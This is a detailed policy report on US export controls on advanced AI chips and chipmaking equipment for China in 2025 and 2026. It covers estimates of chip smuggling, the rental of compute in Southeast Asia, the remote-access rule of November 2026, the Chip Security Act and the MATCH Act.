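Nvidia and AMD tried to repeat that result. In September they pressed the administration to have the AI Overwatch language removed, arguing that broad restrictions would speed up China's own chip development and cause American firms to lose the market, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. But the politics had changed since 2025. Conservative groups, including Heritage Action, had written to House leaders in support of the bills, Semafor reported. In November the Democrats won control of Congress, and Jensen Huang briefly lost his post as Nvidia's chief executive because of a personal scandal. The White House had opposed the bills in the summer. By November it was supplying technical comments and had added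 provisions to the AI Overwatch Act on Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centers, but it still had not given its endorsement, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

On December 3, Tim Scott of the Senate Banking Committee, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed, agreed to include all three. Eastland's sources said that the bills had changed little, that the ban on Blackwell-class chips would last at least 18 months, and that negotiators would release the package within days. As of December 5, 2026, neither house had voted on the package and negotiators had not published its final text, so it is unclear how much of Mast's stricter version survives, including the cancellation of existing licenses. To become law, the bill also needs the president's signature or a congressional override of his veto.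 If lawmakers do not finish before the new Congress convenes on January 3, the bill lapses and its sponsors must start again in a House led by Hakeem Jeffries, a Democrat who has said he strongly supports the chip provisions.

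## Smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad

To use American chips that they could not legally buy, some Chinese firms have bought chips smuggled into China, and others have remotely rented chips in data centers in countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia. Smuggling broke American law from the start, while renting was legal until November 2026, at least as BIS enforced its rules.

### How many chips smugglers brought in

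Nobody keeps a record of smuggled chips, so every figure is inferred from the cases that came to light. The most detailed public estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates with 90% confidence that chips with the combined computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s entered China illegally through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000 H100s, roughly a third of China's computing power at the time.

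A smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain abroad and then reach a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated the quantity of smuggled chips twice, once from chips leaving those supply chains and once from chips reaching users in China.

For the foreign end, its researchers listed the cases in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. The cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for nearly nine-tenths. In one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed it on to China. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China, though other passages imply that at least half arrived. The other case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia catalogued the company's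 sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000.

The researchers then made two corrections. They lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and they raised it because some smuggling escapes notice. The second correction matters far more:

**Smuggled chips = documented chips that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected**

Epoch AI's central guess was that 25% of smuggled chips had been detected, within a range of 10% to 80%. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Its median estimate of the total was 530,000 H100-equivalents, which implies that about 130,000 of the documented ones actually arrived. Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which nobody can observe. If the 130,000 is held fixed, the total rises to 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10% and falls to about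 165,000 at 80%.

To make an estimate from the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold. Sellers are fairly easy to find because trading in these chips is not a crime in China. The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops a month later. Sales per seller are much less certain, so Epoch AI used a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It assumed larger volumes between April and July 2025, when the US had blocked the H20 and one firm reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips. After allowing for buyers who bypass the sellers, Epoch AI reached a median estimate of 700,000.

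Epoch AI averaged the two results, giving more weight to the first. The averaged range is narrower than either original range, which would be justified if the two methods' errors were unrelated. But both methods probably relied on some of the same chips and news reports, so the published range is likely too narrow.

Two earlier estimates are lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, added an estimate for 2025. The table gives medians in H100-equivalents, and these medians need not add up across years.

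| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

The estimates differ mainly in which chips they assume were smuggled. Epoch AI assumed that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, each equivalent to more than two H100s, and ChinaTalk assumed a smaller share. The similarity of the figures is only weak confirmation, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI used the CNAS method to count sellers. The estimates also change a good deal with each new case. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro indictment.

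Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes a September 2026 comparison in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce this kind of gap if exporters hid the shipments from Malaysian officials and importers had no reason to hide them from Chinese officials. At the price per unit of computing power in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate. The gap supports that estimate but doesn't prove it, because trade records also differ for reasons unrelated to smuggling, such as how each country classifies goods.

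Records of individual shipments cover far less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, together worth only $13.4 million. A Reuters review of more than 150 Chinese documents found projects worth over $3 billion designed around restricted Nvidia chips, according to The Business Times' *Jensen Huang exit, US scrutiny imperil US$3 billion in Chinese AI projects*. That sum includes buildings, power systems and plans that may never be carried out.

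Prices suggest that smuggling has not kept up with demand. In the cases Epoch AI studied, resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In October 2026, a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. One reported price is weak evidence, but a price nearly five times as high is hard to explain if smuggled chips are plentiful.

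### Megaspeed and the Chip Security Act

Until November 2026, a Singaporean company with no Chinese parent could bring advanced chips into Malaysia without an American license. When Megaspeed did this, BIS had no application to review, so it had to find out afterward who owned the company and where its chips had gone. C4ADS found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

Accusations that Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion worth of chips into China became public in 2025. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick drew criticism because his department did not put the company on the Entity List. Jensen Huang briefly lost his post at Nvidia in November 2026 in a scandal over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect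 Access* (2026). By the end of that month, Megaspeed was under criminal investigation and the government had put it on a trade blacklist that still lets it buy slower chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China*. Prosecutors have not shown in court that Megaspeed smuggled anything, but a discrepancy of 50,000 chips at one of Nvidia's large customers went unresolved for about a year.

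The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills in the defense package, would make such discrepancies easier to spot. The version that Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 gives BIS 180 days to require that controlled chips have a way of verifying their location before export. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learn that a chip has moved, changed users or been tampered with.

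A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a challenge, which the chip signs with a secret key, and measuring how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets its reply within one millisecond, the signal has covered at most 200 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 100 kilometers and could be in Johor, the Malaysian state next door. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, could not reply over fiber in less than 38 milliseconds. A slow reply proves little, because network congestion also causes delay. The method therefore needs servers near the places where chips are supposed to be.

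Nvidia has argued that building remote controls into chips would give hackers a way in. That objection is strongest against a switch that could disable a chip remotely, which Cotton's bill does not require. A function that only answers a timed challenge adds less risk, though any new firmware function adds some. Foreign customers' distrust is a more serious commercial problem. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, it cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking.

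Nvidia now requires Southeast Asian providers that want to become its cloud partners to use its tracking software, Tom's Hardware reports, which makes it harder to argue that location checks are impractical. But BIS would still need staff to follow up on suspicious results, and location checks would not detect a company in Beijing renting a chip that stays in Johor.

### Why the rules covered the chip but not its use

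Export controls traditionally apply to things that cross a border or change hands. When ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, rents servers in Johor, Malaysia, the chips stay there and belong to someone else. BIS followed this reasoning when it earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not an export.

In October 2023, BIS prohibited exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. This stopped Alibaba from buying H100s for its own building in Singapore. But as National Law Review (2026) points out, the rule did not expressly specify whether a chip was "for" a Chinese company that only rented it, and the industry assumed it was not. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed making cloud providers identify their foreign customers, but it never completed the regulation. In May 2025, BIS warned providers about training AI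 models for Chinese customers if the models could serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025), but ordinary commercial training was still allowed.

Tan (2026) argues in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that BIS could have closed much of this market earlier by attaching conditions to the chips it licensed for foreign data centers. BIS had less power over data centers inside the United States, because selling a chip to a company there is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent.

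The deals grew to involve thousands of chips. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, and Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider. Tencent also reportedly leased 100,000 chips from the American company Oracle for five years. Oracle canceled the lease in early November 2026 after American officials expressed concern, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

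### How much China rents

Cloud providers do not publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American ones, and none would say. For its April 2026 estimate, ChinaTalk added up known projects, using a range of possible sizes for each, and multiplied the total to allow for unreported deals.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that China rents between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper limit is what remains available for rent from the roughly 20 million sold worldwide since 2022, after subtracting chips owned by companies that rent nothing out, chips sold to China and chips reserved for the leading American AI companies. The lower limit counts only what reports attribute to Chinese customers, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to this limit.

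The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that rented chips would supply about 24% of China's computing power by the end of the year and 31% by the end of 2027, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. The institute estimated that three-quarters of the rented capacity would be in Southeast Asia. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives the quantities behind those shares.

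| Estimate | Rented computing power, in H100-equivalents | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 million (600,000 to 1.8 million) | more than a third |
| King, May 2026 | 670,000 to 9 million, probably near the low end | not given |
| Institute for Progress, end of 2026 | about 1 million | 24% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | about 1.2 million in clusters fit for training leading models | a fifth |
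| Institute for Progress, end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 31% |

All the estimates except King's upper limit are roughly a million H100-equivalents for 2026. ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented share fell from over a third to a fifth because it changed its model of China's total computing power, so the drop does not mean that Chinese companies rented less. By ChinaTalk's count, sites with probable Chinese tenants in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October.

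These averages understate the importance of renting for the most advanced models. Rented chips sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones, and ChinaTalk estimates that they provide a third of the computing power suitable for training such models. Chinese companies seem able to train large models abroad, although ChinaTalk's April article had doubted this because of the delay in sending data over long distances. During training, the chips exchange data mainly with one another inside the data center, so their distance from the engineers matters little. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies can only rent or smuggle.

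### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule to limit both smuggling and renting. The rule required a license for advanced chips going to any country, with exceptions. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could buy freely. Most other countries, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, each faced a cap of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 through 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the cap allowed about 50,000 of them. A government could double its cap by adopting controls like the American ones.

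Small buyers were exempt up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Large American cloud companies approved by BIS could build beyond the national caps if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries. The rule also controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed AI models.

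A cap on the chips entering Malaysia would also have limited how many anyone could rent there. ChinaTalk counted 700,000 H100-equivalents in Johor and Batam, fourteen times what the rule would have allowed one ordinary country over three years, though approved cloud companies could have supplied some of the difference. The rule's drawback was that it restricted Swiss banks and Indian universities in order to reach Chinese companies.

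Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said the rule would keep advanced AI from adversaries while sharing its benefits with partners. Nvidia called it "unprecedented and misguided," according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). The Trump administration, which wanted more countries to buy American hardware, agreed with the critics. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS said it would not enforce the rule, arguing that it would burden American firms and offend dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. BIS did not replace the rule for eighteen months.

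### The rule of November 2026

The remote-access rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 limits chips mainly according to who will use them. Access by Chinese companies counts toward its threshold of 12 million TPP, as does access by companies from Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes.

**12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s**

Press reports round this to 750. National Law Review calculates that fewer of the newer chips would reach the limit, at 334 B200s or five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips would be about seven times the limit, and Tencent's 15,000 B200s about 45 times. Even the 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 come to nearly three times the limit. BIS adds up Chinese companies' access across linked data centers, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by splitting one large cluster among several sites.

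| | AI Diffusion Rule | Remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that need a license | Most shipments worldwide | Those for data centers serving Chinese companies above the threshold, and most shipments to five countries |
| Amount allowed without a license | 26.9 million TPP per customer per year | 12 million TPP of access for Chinese companies |
| National caps | About 50,000 H100s over three years for most countries | None |
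| Control on model weights | Yes | No |

The five countries are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than most to let chips reach China. Suppliers need a license to send almost any advanced chip there, but if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, a detailed monthly report to BIS is enough. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. The rule also tightens checks on foundries that make chips for Chinese designers.

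Data centers must now also find out whether Chinese owners control any of their customers, directly or indirectly, and give that information to their chip suppliers. If a data center will not or cannot do so, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. A center that already serves Chinese companies above the threshold has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. American companies' data centers abroad are not exempt. BIS will decide applications case by case and has not said what it will consider.

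The rule leaves two openings. It exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, as a shopping site or video app does. The data-center company DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes to be ByteDance, whose main products rely on recommendations. BIS excludes systems that generate new content from the exemption, but it will have to establish what thousands of identical chips are doing. The rule also covers only foreign data centers, so a Chinese company that loses its servers in Johor could look for others in the United States.

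Nvidia had begun to restrict rentals on its own. According to Tom's Hardware, it told cloud partners that at least 51% of the services under any new deal must go to non-Chinese customers. BIS also restricted what Chinese companies could own abroad. License records that Congress released in November show that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned every application without action. Those chips would have roughly doubled the computing power China uses abroad.

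### Whether BIS had the authority

The 2018 export-control law lets BIS regulate exports and transfers of goods, software and technology, but it does not mention renting. BIS had supported a bill to fill that gap, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let it regulate remote use of controlled chips, including those in data centers on American soil. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House passed the bill in January 2026 by an overwhelming majority, but the Senate has not passed it. The bill is not among the three in the defense package, and it will lapse on January 3 unless the Senate acts. WilmerHale notes a tension, since BIS appeared to believe it needed a new law but issued the rule without one.

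BIS responds by tying the license to the hardware. If a data center in Johor stops serving a Malaysian bank and starts serving ByteDance, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer of the chips within Malaysia, which the law lets it control. This argument is reasonable when an exporter supplies chips knowing how the buyer will use them, but more strained when the chips have sat in the same building for two years under the same owner. WilmerHale also notes that the rule does not identify the prohibition that the 90-day licenses would give relief from.

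BIS now says that the phrase "for an entity" in the October 2023 rule always covered chips in a data center where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. On that reading, some of the largest rental deals in Southeast Asia were illegal from the start, and BIS has advised the companies involved to report themselves. The companies would presumably reply that they had relied on BIS's published advice that computing services were not exports.

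BIS's announcement credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS must therefore run a licensing system it did not design, which matters for enforcement but has little bearing on whether the rule is legal.

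### Should rental have stayed open?

Tan gives several reasons why a government worried about China might still let Chinese companies rent computing power. The United States can see more of what happens in a data center than inside China, and surveillance law lets it collect foreigners' data from American cloud providers. Rentals also earn money for American companies. And while renting continues, Washington can threaten to stop it, though it can carry out that threat only once.

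The argument from visibility is weaker than it sounds because it works best for data centers that American companies run, and most of the capacity ChinaTalk traced is at sites in Johor run by other operators. Cloud providers generally say they do not monitor customers' work. Outside researchers still cannot tell whether China rents 670,000 H100-equivalents or several times that, though intelligence agencies may know more. The new customer checks should give Washington some of this information, even where BIS lets the rental continue.

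Both sides claim their approach gives Washington more leverage over Beijing. Tan argues for restraint because a threat loses its force once carried out. Supporters of controls answer that Beijing has little reason to bargain over H200 licenses while its companies can rent something better in Malaysia. BIS can keep part of the threat in reserve by licensing rentals case by case, approving some and later refusing to renew them.

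China could retaliate against the remote-access rule, as it did in 2025 when it answered the Affiliates Rule with sweeping controls on rare earths. By early December 2026 it had not imposed similar controls. Five days after the rule took effect, Beijing extended the suspension of its ban on mineral exports to the United States.

Much of the burden falls on the host countries. Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* describes Southeast Asian governments that want data centers for economic growth but must also keep Chinese companies from using them to reach restricted chips. BIS has said it may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia now plans to make data centers disclose their chip imports and power use. If American conditions become too demanding, operators could switch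 to Chinese chips, but for now China has few to export.

The case for closing the rental market is that a ban on selling Blackwell chips to Tencent achieves much less if Tencent can use 15,000 of them through a Japanese provider. Training a model or analyzing intelligence does not require having the chips on site, although some military uses, such as autonomous weapons, do. American AI companies also compete with models that Chinese rivals train on rented American chips.

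How much the rule slows China depends mostly on enforcement. In ChinaTalk's model, the rule delays China's supply of computing power for advanced AI by a little more than a month by the end of 2028 for every ten percentage points of rented computing power it blocks. To cause the six-month delay in the article's title, BIS would have to block about half of the rented computing power. The capabilities of Chinese models may be delayed less, because Chinese companies can also learn from American models.

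Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, is one of the Chinese developers that rely on rented chips. After the White House said that Moonshot had used Blackwell chips in Thailand, the company discussed renting 8,000 or more in Europe to serve its customers, according to Tom's Hardware. Under one proposal, it would have had to pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer.

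## Controls on chipmaking equipment

Chinese companies that cannot buy, smuggle or rent enough American chips can order Chinese ones. The factories that make them depend on machines that come mostly from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The three governments have withheld the best machines, which has kept SMIC, China's leading foundry, near the 7-nanometer node that TSMC reached in 2018. But China has kept buying older machines in large numbers, and Congress is now deciding whether to stop those sales too.

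### What the machines do

A factory builds a chip in layers. A deposition machine adds a thin film to the silicon wafer. A lithography machine, or scanner, projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating on top of the film. An etcher then cuts away the film wherever the pattern has left it uncovered. Inspection tools detect defects and measure how well the new layer lines up with the ones below. The wafer goes through this cycle dozens of times.

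The scanner determines how fine the pattern can be, because light cannot print lines much closer together than its own wavelength allows:

**Closest spacing of lines = 0.5 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture**

The spacing runs from the center of one line to the center of the next, and the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use 193-nanometer light. These immersion scanners hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. The smallest line spacing they can print is therefore about 71 nanometers, or roughly 80 in practice. Most extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5-nanometer light and have an aperture of 0.33, so their limit is about 20 nanometers.

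Node names such as "7-nanometer" no longer match any dimension on the chip. The finest wires in a 7-nanometer chip are about 40 nanometers apart, and those in a 5-nanometer chip about 30. An EUV scanner can print wires at either spacing in one exposure, while a DUV scanner needs more than one.

### How to print finer lines with DUV light

To place lines 40 nanometers apart, a factory can use a DUV scanner twice:

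1. The factory covers the wafer with a hard film and then a light-sensitive coating.
2. The scanner prints narrow lines 80 nanometers apart in the coating, and an etcher cuts them into the film.
3. The factory applies a fresh coating. The scanner prints the same lines again, shifted by 40 nanometers so that they fall halfway between the first set, and the etcher cuts these into the film as well.
4. The film now has a line every 40 nanometers, and a last etch copies the lines into the material underneath.

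The two sets of lines must be aligned precisely. Lines 20 nanometers wide should have 20-nanometer gaps between them. If the second set lands 4 nanometers off, the gaps alternate between 16 and 24 nanometers, and neighboring wires may touch. The export rules therefore classify immersion scanners by how accurately they align one exposure with another. The Dutch controls of 2023 cover scanners that align to within 1.5 nanometers. ASML's NXT:2000i meets that threshold, and its NXT:1980i narrowly misses it.

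Another method relies less on the scanner. A deposition machine coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film, and an etcher removes the original line, leaving two thin walls in its place. Repeating the process gives four walls. The quality of the result then depends on the deposition and etching machines, which is one reason the controls cover them too.

A factory without EUV can print the wires of a 7-nanometer chip with two exposures, but at 5 nanometers the same layer needs three or four, all aligned with one another. That makes 7 nanometers a natural stopping point for such a factory, though not an absolute limit. ASML told congressional investigators that its DUV machines could reach 3 to 5 nanometers only with advanced deposition and etching equipment, and that too few of the chips would work for production to be economical. SMIC may be close to its stopping point. Hindustan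 Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* quotes David Dai of the brokerage Bernstein as saying that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have.

### What the extra steps cost

Repeated exposures use up machine time and give each chip more chances to fail. According to Hindustan Times, industry insiders estimate that about 40% of advanced chips made this way work, compared with the usual 80%. The example below uses those two yields and assumes all other inputs. Each factory's scanners can make 240,000 exposures a month, and each wafer has room for 90 large AI dies.

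| | Factory with EUV | Factory with DUV only |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures per wafer (assumed) | 40 | 60 |
| Wafers per month | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Dies per wafer (assumed) | 90 | 90 |
| Yield (reported) | 80% | 40% |
| Good dies per wafer | 72 | 36 |
| Good dies per month | 432,000 | 144,000 |

The factory without EUV produces a third as many good dies. The number of extra steps explains only part of its lower yield. If every round of exposure and etching ruined the same share of dies in both factories, going from 40 rounds to 60 would lower the yield from 80% to about 72%. For the yield to fall to 40%, each round must also ruin more dies, about 1.5% instead of 0.6%. The need for tighter alignment would have that effect. SMIC can reduce such losses with practice, so the 40% yield may improve.

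A government willing to pay for waste can make up for low yield by buying more machines. In the example, the second factory could match the first with three times as many scanners. Denying China EUV machines therefore limits how advanced its chips can be, but it limits how many China can make only if China also runs short of DUV machines.

### How the controls grew, 2019 to 2024

For decades, American policy let China buy older chipmaking equipment while reserving the newest for allies, so the machines China could buy improved over time but stayed some years behind. Denying China EUV in 2019 set a firmer limit. A Chinese customer had a machine on order, but it contained too little American technology for Washington to block the sale. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, recounts that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo took the matter to the Dutch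 prime minister, Mark Rutte, and that American officials shared an intelligence assessment. The machine never shipped. ASML spent 17 years and €6 billion bringing EUV to market, according to IAPS, which considers the technology a major bottleneck for China.

BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, but on lenient terms. It presumed denial only for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometers or below and judged other license applications case by case. One toolmaker applied for 196 licenses to supply SMIC or its affiliates between 2021 and 2024. BIS approved 110, denied 22, and had either returned or not yet decided the rest. The approved machines were probably for older nodes, but many machines can be used for both older and newer ones.

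The October 2022 rules restricted the most specialized machines throughout China and the rest only at particular factories. They also banned unlicensed American help. Until then, toolmakers' staff had helped Chinese chipmakers plan factories, install machines and fix problems in advanced production. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a November 2024 CSIS study, cites industry sources who said this help sometimes included contract research on advanced manufacturing processes. Chinese customers responded to the ban by asking suppliers to remove American citizens from their supply chains and to ship from outside the United States.

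American toolmakers already commonly shipped to China from other countries. According to CSIS, the three large American toolmakers' sales to China were 1.6 times US exports of chipmaking machines to China in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024. Companies had moved production to places such as Singapore and Malaysia, partly to avoid rules that applied only to goods leaving the United States.

Japan's controls of July 2023 covered equipment ranging from cleaning machines to inspection tools. The Dutch controls that followed in September required a license for ASML's three most advanced immersion models, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i. The American update of October 2023 covered the older NXT:1970i and 1980i, but only for factories making advanced chips. A year later the Netherlands took over licensing of those two models.

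In December 2024, alongside new controls on memory, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended US controls over machines made abroad. The rule covered certain advanced machines going to any buyer in China, and a much longer list of machines and parts if the buyer was a specially marked company on the Entity List. BIS also listed Chinese toolmakers to make it harder for them to get foreign parts. A Chinese factory that had already imported a machine and stored it in a warehouse could still install it later without a new license, provided that the factory had always been the intended user. This exemption mattered because Chinese chipmakers had bought so many machines that some were probably still waiting to be installed.

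BIS has made no substantive change to its equipment controls since then, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*.

### $38 billion of tools in 2024

In October 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that China had spent $38 billion in 2024 with the world's five largest toolmakers: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. That was 66% more than in 2022 and 39% of the companies' worldwide revenue. The committee's report, *Selling the Forges of the Future*, bases the total on figures that the five companies supplied.

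The committee added up each company's revenue from chip factories in China, including both new machines and maintenance. Most of the figures are for fiscal years, which end at different times, so the total doesn't match any one calendar year. The committee also used a single exchange rate for all years. Its rate of $1.14 to the euro, compared with an average of about $1.08 in 2024, adds around half a billion dollars to ASML's share. Leaving out smaller suppliers such as Nikon and Canon lowers the total. The five companies it covers account for 80% to 85% of the world market.

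These choices barely affect the conclusion that China depends heavily on foreign tools. But much of the $38 billion went to factories making simple chips for cars and appliances, so the total does not measure spending on equipment for AI chips. The committee does not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law. Some toolmakers also attributed the increase to customers elsewhere cutting their spending in 2023, which let them deliver older Chinese orders. CSIS adds that Chinese chipmakers bought early because they expected tighter controls.

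ASML's sales have since become less dependent on China. China accounted for 36% of the company's revenue in 2024, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). That share fell to 29.1% in 2025, and ASML expects it to be about 20% in 2026, according to Zhang's *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026).

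### What Chinese factories could still get

Most chipmaking machines can make both simple and advanced chips. To spare ordinary chipmaking, the three governments left many of these machines out of their countrywide bans and blocked sales only to certain factories. A Chinese company could therefore buy an NXT:1980i for a factory making 28-nanometer chips, although the same scanner can make 7-nanometer ones. Chinese orders for that model nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the newly restricted 2050i and 2100i fell to zero. China's share of ASML's immersion scanners, by number of machines, rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024.

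Hindustan Times cites an estimate of at least 340 DUV machines in Chinese factories, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Nobody outside China knows how many of them make advanced chips. The House committee suspects that companies are moving some machines from older factories to newer ones, and inspectors would struggle to rule that out.

Controls on particular companies are also easy to get around when related companies can still buy. The memory maker CXMT is on a Pentagon list, but its sister company CXJD is not restricted and buys from all five toolmakers. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to restricted Chinese companies fell by $900 million, while its sales rose by more than that to companies that the US government listed only later. Some of the new customers may have been taking over the work of the old ones.

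American companies have nonetheless lost ground to foreign rivals. In 2024 the three American toolmakers together sold $786 million of equipment to Chinese companies already on an American restricted list. Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. The difference is most awkward for the US government in etching and deposition, where Tokyo Electron competes directly with Lam and Applied Materials. ASML has no American competitor in lithography.

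Chinese toolmakers also need parts, such as lenses, lasers, valves and pumps. Toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other firms, so if only finished machines are banned, Chinese toolmakers can still build their own from foreign parts. The December 2024 rules restrict many American parts, but allied governments restrict fewer parts. The committee recommended asking the industry each year which parts matter most.

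The largest remaining gap is servicing. ASML and Tokyo Electron are still allowed to maintain machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, including machines they could no longer sell there. ChinaTalk reports that servicing can provide up to 25% of a toolmaker's income and that the companies keep full-time staff at their customers' factories.

### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026 to close several of these gaps. It is among the three bills cleared for the annual defense bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version 36 to 8, and the Senate version (U.S. Senate, *MATCH Act*, 2026) has sponsors from both parties.

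Its central measure is a countrywide ban on all immersion DUV scanners, whoever the buyer is. An early version also banned etchers that work at very low temperatures, but the sponsors dropped that provision, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The House committee had recommended a broader ban on sales of every machine that handles 300-millimeter wafers, the standard size in modern factories.

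The bill also names SMIC, Huawei, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and the foundry Hua Hong. All their factories, subsidiaries and affiliates would face a presumption of denial for equipment, spare parts, software updates and repairs. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting individual factories to restricting whole companies, so that SMIC could no longer buy a scanner for an old factory and move it to a new one.

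| | Rules now | Under the MATCH Act |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | The Netherlands has let none go to China since 2019 | American law would preserve the ban |
| NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i | Dutch license for any Chinese buyer | Countrywide ban |
| NXT:1970i and 1980i | Barred only from certain Chinese factories | Countrywide ban |
| Servicing by ASML and Tokyo Electron | Mostly allowed | Presumption of denial at the five companies |

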